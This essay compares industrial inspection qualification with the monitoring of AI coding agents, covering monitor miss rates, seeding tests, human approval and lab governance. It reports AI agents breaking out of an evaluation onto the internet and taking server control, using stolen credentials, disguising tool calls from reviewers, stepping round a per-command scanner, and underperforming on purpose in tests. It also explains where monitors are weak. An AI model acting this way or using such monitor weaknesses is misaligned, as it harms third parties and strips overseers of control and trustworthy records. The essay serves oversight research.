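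It can be harder to establish the right answers. A technician who cuts a notch in a steel plate knows where it is, but nobody can directly observe why a model gave an answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations that deal with this in three ways:

- The researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor then has to detect the hint's influence.
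- They set problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- They set tasks where they can check the outcome directly. For example, if a model passes the tests for an impossible coding task, it must have cheated.

Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in these tests than monitors that read only actions and answers.

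The first method can go wrong if the change has no real effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a monitor could tell that a model was giving wrong answers on purpose. The researchers ran each problem 30 times with the model given a reason to underperform and 30 times without one. Where the reason had no effect, chance alone still produced an apparent effect about half the time, and the monitor was penalised for missing behaviour that had not happened. The researchers now use some of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the others to score the monitor.

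In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues score monitors by multiplying the detection rate by the share of harmless cases the monitor passes. Unlike accuracy, this score doesn't depend on how common harmful cases are. But a score of 0.81 could mean 90% detection with a 10% false alarm rate, or 81% detection with no false alarms. Over a million harmless actions, the first monitor would raise 100,000 false alarms and the second none, so a developer still needs both rates.

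### Five miss rates for one monitor

Anthropic's auto mode has several published miss rates. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds results from two later tests. In one, researchers replaced a permission prompt in each of 1,053 coding sessions with a clearly dangerous command. In the other, the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test with 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as cleaning up old code branches. Its designers placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things that were off limits.

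| Harmful cases | Number | Miss rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions that an employee refused or that were flagged later | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Generated attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands placed in permission prompts | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | Not given | 7% | Anthropic |
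| Actions just beyond what the user had authorised | 142 | 81% | besthub.dev |

Some of the differences may come from changes to the classifier, but the choice of cases clearly matters a lot. A command that sends passwords to a stranger looks wrong in almost any context, while deleting a branch is wrong only if the user didn't ask for it. In most of the misses on real actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

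The 81% also includes actions that the classifier never checked, because auto mode lets some actions through automatically, including edits inside the project folder. For the actions that did reach the classifier, besthub.dev reports a miss rate of 70.3%. Together with the other published counts, this implies that the classifier missed 64 harmful actions and that another 51 never reached it, so a better classifier would not have caught those 51. The test's labels are also uncertain, because a Claude model produced them with human checks and people could reasonably disagree about what a vague request authorises.

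The 52 real actions are the closest to ordinary use, but they leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed, just as service records leave out cracks that nobody has found. If the unnoticed actions were also harder for the classifier to catch, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

### What a perfect score leaves possible

Confidence bounds work the same way for monitors as for inspections. If a monitor catches all 299 test cases, that supports a detection rate of at least 99% at 95% confidence. Suppose the monitor watches a million actions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. With a miss rate of 1%, it would miss one of the ten daily harmful actions about every ten days.

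With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor would also send about 1,000 harmless actions a day to review. Only about one in 100 flagged actions would be harmful.

To support a claim of at most one miss a year at this volume, the developer would need to show a miss rate below one in 3,650. That takes about 11,000 test cases without a miss, and those cases would have to represent the harmful actions that occur in practice.

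The published samples of real misbehaviour are much smaller. A 17% miss rate in 52 actions is about nine misses, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 28%. False alarms are easier to measure because harmless actions are plentiful. Anthropic could use 10,000 real ones.

Software tests are easy to repeat, and repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try to hijack an agent with hostile text in 72 scenarios. The testers ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but it is 4% if only the 72 different scenarios are counted.

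This result is also weak evidence of how much auto mode contributed, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks themselves and left the monitor almost nothing to catch. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, or about two of the 2,160 attempts against the three models.

### Difficulty without a crack size

A probability-of-detection (POD) curve is useful partly because a larger crack is usually both easier to find and more dangerous. Harmful actions by an AI agent follow this pattern less closely. Deleting a company's main database is very harmful and easy to spot, while a small change to access settings could be just as harmful and look like routine maintenance.

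Developers do grade severity; OpenAI, for example, uses a scale from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. But in Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), where 16 models scored 2,904 coding sessions with inserted failures on a scale from 1 to 10, some models consistently judged more severely than others, even though all used written scoring guides. A curve of detection against severity would therefore depend on which model graded the severity.

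The evaluation organisation METR (2026) has tried a different scale, based on how long a task would take a person. It tests monitors on agents doing tasks that range from two minutes to four hours, and makes the detection rates comparable by setting each threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of runs without misbehaviour. Different laboratories could measure task length in the same way, but the set has only six main tasks so far, and misbehaviour isn't necessarily hard to see in a long task.

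OpenAI's plots of monitoring performance against the length of the model's reasoning are perhaps the closest equivalent to a POD curve. Monitors generally do better when the model writes more. But the model controls how long its reasoning is, and GPT-6 Astra tends to write less than its predecessor. Until there is a better scale, separate miss rates for each kind of harmful action would be more informative than a single average.

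### Cases the developer has not seen

ENIQ's advice to keep a separate qualification set also applies to monitors. Anthropic used the same 52 real actions to tune the first stage of its classifier, compare designs and report the miss rate, so the reported rate is probably somewhat too low.

Apollo's attacks provided a better check. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and kept another secret. After Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's code repositories, Apollo tested it on the secret set. The classifier caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

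This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had seen. A type of failure that was entirely absent from a monitor's development would be harder to catch, just as ultrasonic networks missed cracks in unfamiliar specimens. A developer could test for this weakness by excluding every example of, say, leaked personal data while building the monitor, and then testing it on those examples.

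### Seeding real traffic

A supervisor can add a harmful action to a copy of an agent's record and see whether the monitor flags it, much as a nuclear plant can paste virtual flaws into copies of scan files. The action never runs. A developer could collect 299 results in an afternoon, far faster than a plant could, but creating 299 cases that really differ would take longer.

Seeding a finished record tests the monitor without involving the agent. Testing both together requires putting the agent in a setting where it could misbehave, and it may realise it is being tested. OpenAI reran the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and simulated tools. The reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the reruns, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from a mix of models.

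Awareness of this kind doesn't always make a model behave well, and the model can also be wrong. Anthropic investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

The simulated tasks produced 34 flags at severity 3 or above, but this number alone can't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed. No flag reached severity 4, which is for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. At the time of the report, OpenAI's monitor had given that rating only to false alarms and artificial test cases, so OpenAI had no confirmed real cases with which to measure how often the monitor missed the most serious behaviour.

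Developers can rerun recordings of real incidents, as inspection companies can with old scans. OpenAI retrospectively tested the safeguards on its public products against the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and concluded that they would have prevented it. Such a test is useful, but even if it was a clean success, one detection in one case only supports claiming a detection rate of at least 5%. The people running the test also knew beforehand what had happened.

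### Shared blind spots and changing models

Anthropic uses a Claude model to check a Claude agent, and OpenAI also uses its own models as monitors. If an agent mistakenly concludes that a vague request authorises an action, a monitor with similar training may reach the same conclusion. The published miss rates don't show how often this happens. Developers could find out by running monitors from several companies on the same cases and counting the misses they share.

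Anthropic's test with 1,053 dangerous commands shows how shared misses can distort an estimate. Human testers judged the same commands and blocked 143 of them, while the classifier blocked 937. Both blocked 137. The formula for estimating a total from the overlap between two readers gives

143 × 937 / 137 = 978

The true total was 1,053. The formula gives an estimate of about 35 commands missed by both the people and the classifier, but the real number was 110. It would also put the classifier's miss rate at 4% instead of 11%. The people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, and two similar AI models might share even more of their misses.

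Frequent changes to AI systems also make misses harder to measure. A nuclear plant may use the same probe and software for years, but AI developers replace both monitors and agents every few months. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring for safety. By September, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra had much more control over its reasoning and was harder to monitor.

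It also matters which part of the system a test covered. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it, to clarify that its adversarial testing had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

Some of this is easier to manage with software than with physical test pieces. EPRI had to ship metal mockups to Sweden for the Ringhals qualification, whereas Guan and colleagues have put most of their monitoring tests online. After every update to a monitor, a developer can run thousands of stored cases and see which ones the new version no longer catches. Stored cases become less useful once developers have tuned their monitors to them, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

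### A target that can respond

Unlike a crack in a part, an AI system might learn to avoid detection. It can do this without planning to, because if a monitor's catches are penalised during training, the misbehaviour it misses may become more common. Anthropic says it modified a monitor used in training to avoid giving models an incentive to evade the monitor.

A model might also react if it knows a monitor is present. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from many laboratories, raised this as an open question. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can become less revealing when the model knows a monitor is reading it.

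An average detection rate doesn't put a floor under a monitor's performance when the AI system can change which harmful actions it takes. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of harmful action, and a monitor catches every case of 99 kinds and none of the last. Its average detection rate is 99%. If these were kinds of cracks, the rate would stay near 99% as long as the mix stayed the same. But if an AI system switched to the one kind the monitor always misses, the rate would fall to zero. Testing a million cases from the original mix wouldn't help, because a confidence bound covers only chance variation in the sample.

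Supporters of worst-case testing reply that skilled testers should look for the cases most likely to get past the monitor and report the detection rate on those, rather than the average. In the example, a tester who found the hundredth kind would report 0% instead of 99%, and the developer could fix the weakness before an AI system exploited it. If the monitor caught nearly everything the testers could devise, an AI system no better than them at finding weaknesses would probably rarely get past it either.

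This is a good reply, and it resembles the use of worst-case defects in qualification. But engineers can often use physics to identify the crack that is hardest to detect, and there is no similar theory for harmful actions. The most malicious actions are not necessarily the hardest to detect. Auto mode missed 7% of Apollo's attacks after the improvements, while an earlier version had missed 17% of real actions by agents that were trying to help. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

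The result also depends on how well the testers searched. METR reports that in three weeks, two outside researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Earlier testing had evidently missed the worst cases, and a more capable model might find other vulnerabilities.

Whether to rely on a monitor's average or worst-case results depends on why an agent causes harm. An agent that deletes the wrong files by mistake isn't trying to hide it, so an average miss rate is meaningful if the test cases resemble real mistakes. Worst-case results are the better guide when an agent deliberately evades monitoring, but the tests need repeating as models improve. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules.

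Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) proposes new rounds of adversarial testing when a developer releases a new version of a monitor or when the risk from the models it watches increases. Requalifying this often would be very expensive for inspection companies, because each round could need new specimens. Retesting an AI monitor mainly takes time from people who can think of attacks that nobody has tried.

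## Human approval in the monitoring of AI systems

A monitor prevents harm only if someone or something stops the action it flags. This is often a person who approves each action before it runs or reviews alerts afterwards. The experiments on inspectors suggest that people will do both jobs badly when nearly everything they see is harmless.

### Users who approve almost everything

Anthropic's coding agent used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic, users approved 97% of these requests. That doesn't prove they were careless, because most commands were probably safe. Their settings are better evidence of how closely they supervised the agent. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions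 started with the permission checks switched off.

In a test, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 dangerous commands to a different paid tester in a permission prompt. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They approved the dangerous command 86% of the time. By comparison, Bertović's trainees accepted 54% of the errors in a faulty inspection report.

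Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and people working on real projects might be more careful. But testers may have blocked some of the commands by chance. If they refused 3% of all prompts regardless of content, that would account for about a fifth of the dangerous commands they blocked.

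Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many probably just wanted a different approach, but they were at least reading the plans. This is a reason to ask people about a few large decisions instead of hundreds of small ones. However, an agent can depart from an approved plan, so something still has to check its individual actions.

### What a person adds to an automated check

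The counts from this test also make it possible to work out how a person and the auto-mode classifier would have done together.

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one can block | 943 | 89.6% |
| Both must object | 137 | 13.0% |

Adding human approval to the classifier would have stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of them.

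The last row shows the danger of letting a person overrule every block with one click. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, but they hadn't seen its verdict. A warning would probably have made many of them look harder, so the 13% figure is pessimistic. Still, the inspector who passed the United 328 fan blade saw the software's marks and dismissed them.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode, so these figures can't be converted into a rate of harm across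 all sessions.

### Four failures around one break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows in unusual detail how a laboratory's staff handle alerts. OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation include an example of each of the four points where inspections fail.

There was no signal where no monitor covered the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had used its reasoning monitors mainly on other work, such as its staff's use of coding agents, and they did not cover every research run. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this judgement after the event, when it knew what to look for.

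Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) encountered an unflagged signal in their own investigation for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They examined about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-sounding description. A footnote quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the investigation says that the AI reader's account failed to make the deception clear. A second AI reader then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

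On 27 June, staff dismissed a security tool's alert about a port sweep, a search for open connections on a network. They had traced it to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using a software-package server as a message board and as a route into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A port sweep during a hacking test has an easy innocent explanation, as does a warm spot on a painted fan blade, but the message board was harder to explain.

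OpenAI also did not act effectively on an earlier finding. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. In early July, heavy agent activity made the package server unavailable, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the message board was. Staff closed the known weaknesses and restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC.

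OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Like the inspection failures, the case can't show how often staff are right to let a flagged run continue.

### Pausing until someone clears the alert

On 27 June, the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. Under the rules in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

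The new rule is safer, but an hour could pass before a pause, because OpenAI also allows the monitoring system up to 30 minutes to issue the alert. A pause within an hour would have been fast enough to limit the Hugging Face attack, in which agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator access across several clusters. It would not help against a command that deletes a database in a second.

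OpenAI is therefore automating some of the stops. It is working on a way to end evaluations if paged staff do not respond. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), says that training now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

### Industrial qualification and OpenAI's reviews

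Industrial qualification is the approval of an inspection system, whereas OpenAI's reviews are for approving the model that will be monitored, along with its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the safeguards into three stages: research, use by staff, and release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk. A safety case is therefore more like ENIQ's technical justification than a blind trial. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

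| | Industrial qualification (ENIQ) | OpenAI's reviews |
|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | A frozen inspection system | A model and its safeguards at one stage |
| Who decides | An independent qualification body | Company leaders, advised by an internal group |
| What reopens the question | Any relevant technical change | More capability from further training, or riskier uses |
| Who investigates a serious miss | The operator, and a regulator if it chooses | The company, and outsiders if it invites them |

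Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, who also answer for the product schedule, accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees the leaders. This review is less independent than qualification under ENIQ, where even an in-house qualification body must be independent of the people who want the inspection approved.

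The two approaches also differ on what counts as a change. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. At least every six months, it must also consider whether its reports on the most capable models need updating. Someone has to judge whether a change is large enough to matter, whereas a plant can check whether its software is still the qualified version. A strict freeze would be impossible during training, which changes the model at every step. Developers could instead freeze the conditions of a run, such as the tools and network connections it may use, and require new approval before anyone loosens them.

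A review before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents escaped during an evaluation. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Testing an agent's hacking ability can damage other people's computers, whereas an ultrasonic system can be tested on a steel mockup without endangering a reactor. Approval therefore has to come before the test, which is the best argument for requiring safety cases during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its risk assessments to models released outside the company and only in some cases to internal ones.

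The NTSB and NRC choose their own questions after a serious miss. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge weighing the risk that companies might stop inviting outside investigators. They could not run the model behind most of the attack.

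METR has since asked for more access, so that investigators can run all the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An earlier exercise shows that companies can agree to better terms. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more editorial independence than in previous evaluations.

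### Which sign-off practices carry over

Seeding is the inspection method that applies best to monitoring AI systems. Anthropic's experiment used seeding to test reviewers, and a company could do the same with its own staff by occasionally showing them a dangerous request that can't run. It could then tell them immediately if they approved it, since this kind of feedback seemed to help inspectors in Virkkunen's small trial. Testing customers this way would be harder to justify without their consent.

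Blind second review is worth keeping for releases and serious alerts. It makes little sense for routine commands, where even a first human reviewer added only six catches to the classifier's 937. A second AI reader costs little to run, but METR's second reader made a misleading account milder. A reader from another developer, or a person who looks at the original record before seeing any summary, would be a better check.

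Written reasons for dismissing an alert would also have been useful on 27 June. Staff could have recorded why they thought the run was safe to continue and what would change their minds, such as agents gaining administrator access. The next team would then have had an explanation to test when the server failed a week later. Staff can write such reasons for a few serious alerts a week, but not for hundreds a day.

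The volume of alarms also makes it hard to protect review time. In the earlier example of a monitor that checks a million actions a day, reviewers receive about 1,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, these take 83 hours to review, a day's work for more than ten people. If each took the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for a critical alert, the company would need more than 60 people. Pausing the agent during the review removes some of the time pressure, but only if managers accept the delay. The examiner in the earlier example faced similar pressure from plant managers who kept asking whether the analysis was finished.

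The hardest case is a reviewer who can't judge the work. NDT inspectors must be certified in their method, but anyone can approve an agent's command without understanding it. An AI laboratory's experts may understand each command but have far too many to read, so they rely on AI summaries. Unlike a crack, an agent can also falsify the record that reviewers read. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised tool calls in parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Reviewers need a log that the agent can't control.

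### Blocking actions without a person

The case for automatic blocking rests on speed and consistency. Auto mode checks an action before it runs, and its detection rate in Anthropic's experiment stayed flat regardless of session length. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier stopped the commands before they ran, whereas a person paged half an hour later could only have helped with the repairs.

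A mistaken block also usually does little harm, because the agent can try another route or ask the user. But if a classifier judges one command at a time, trying other routes can give the agent repeated chances to find something the classifier will let through. OpenAI describes a model that deliberately worked around a scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the whole sequence. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions.

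Another objection is that software often can't determine what the user has authorised. Auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions in the independent test designed around this problem. The user knows what a vague request was meant to include, so briefly asking what they intended may be more useful than asking them whether a command is dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

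It makes sense to let software stop an agent without human approval, but to let only a person restart it after a serious block. Stopping is usually easy to undo, and the person then has one decision to make and time to investigate. Tasks that are dangerous to leave half finished, such as moving a live database, are exceptions and need a safe stopping point planned in advance.

Auto mode currently returns to manual approvals after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This sends the most suspicious sessions back to prompts that people tend to click through. Stopping the session and showing the user a summary of the blocked actions would be safer, especially if the user had to give a reason for continuing.
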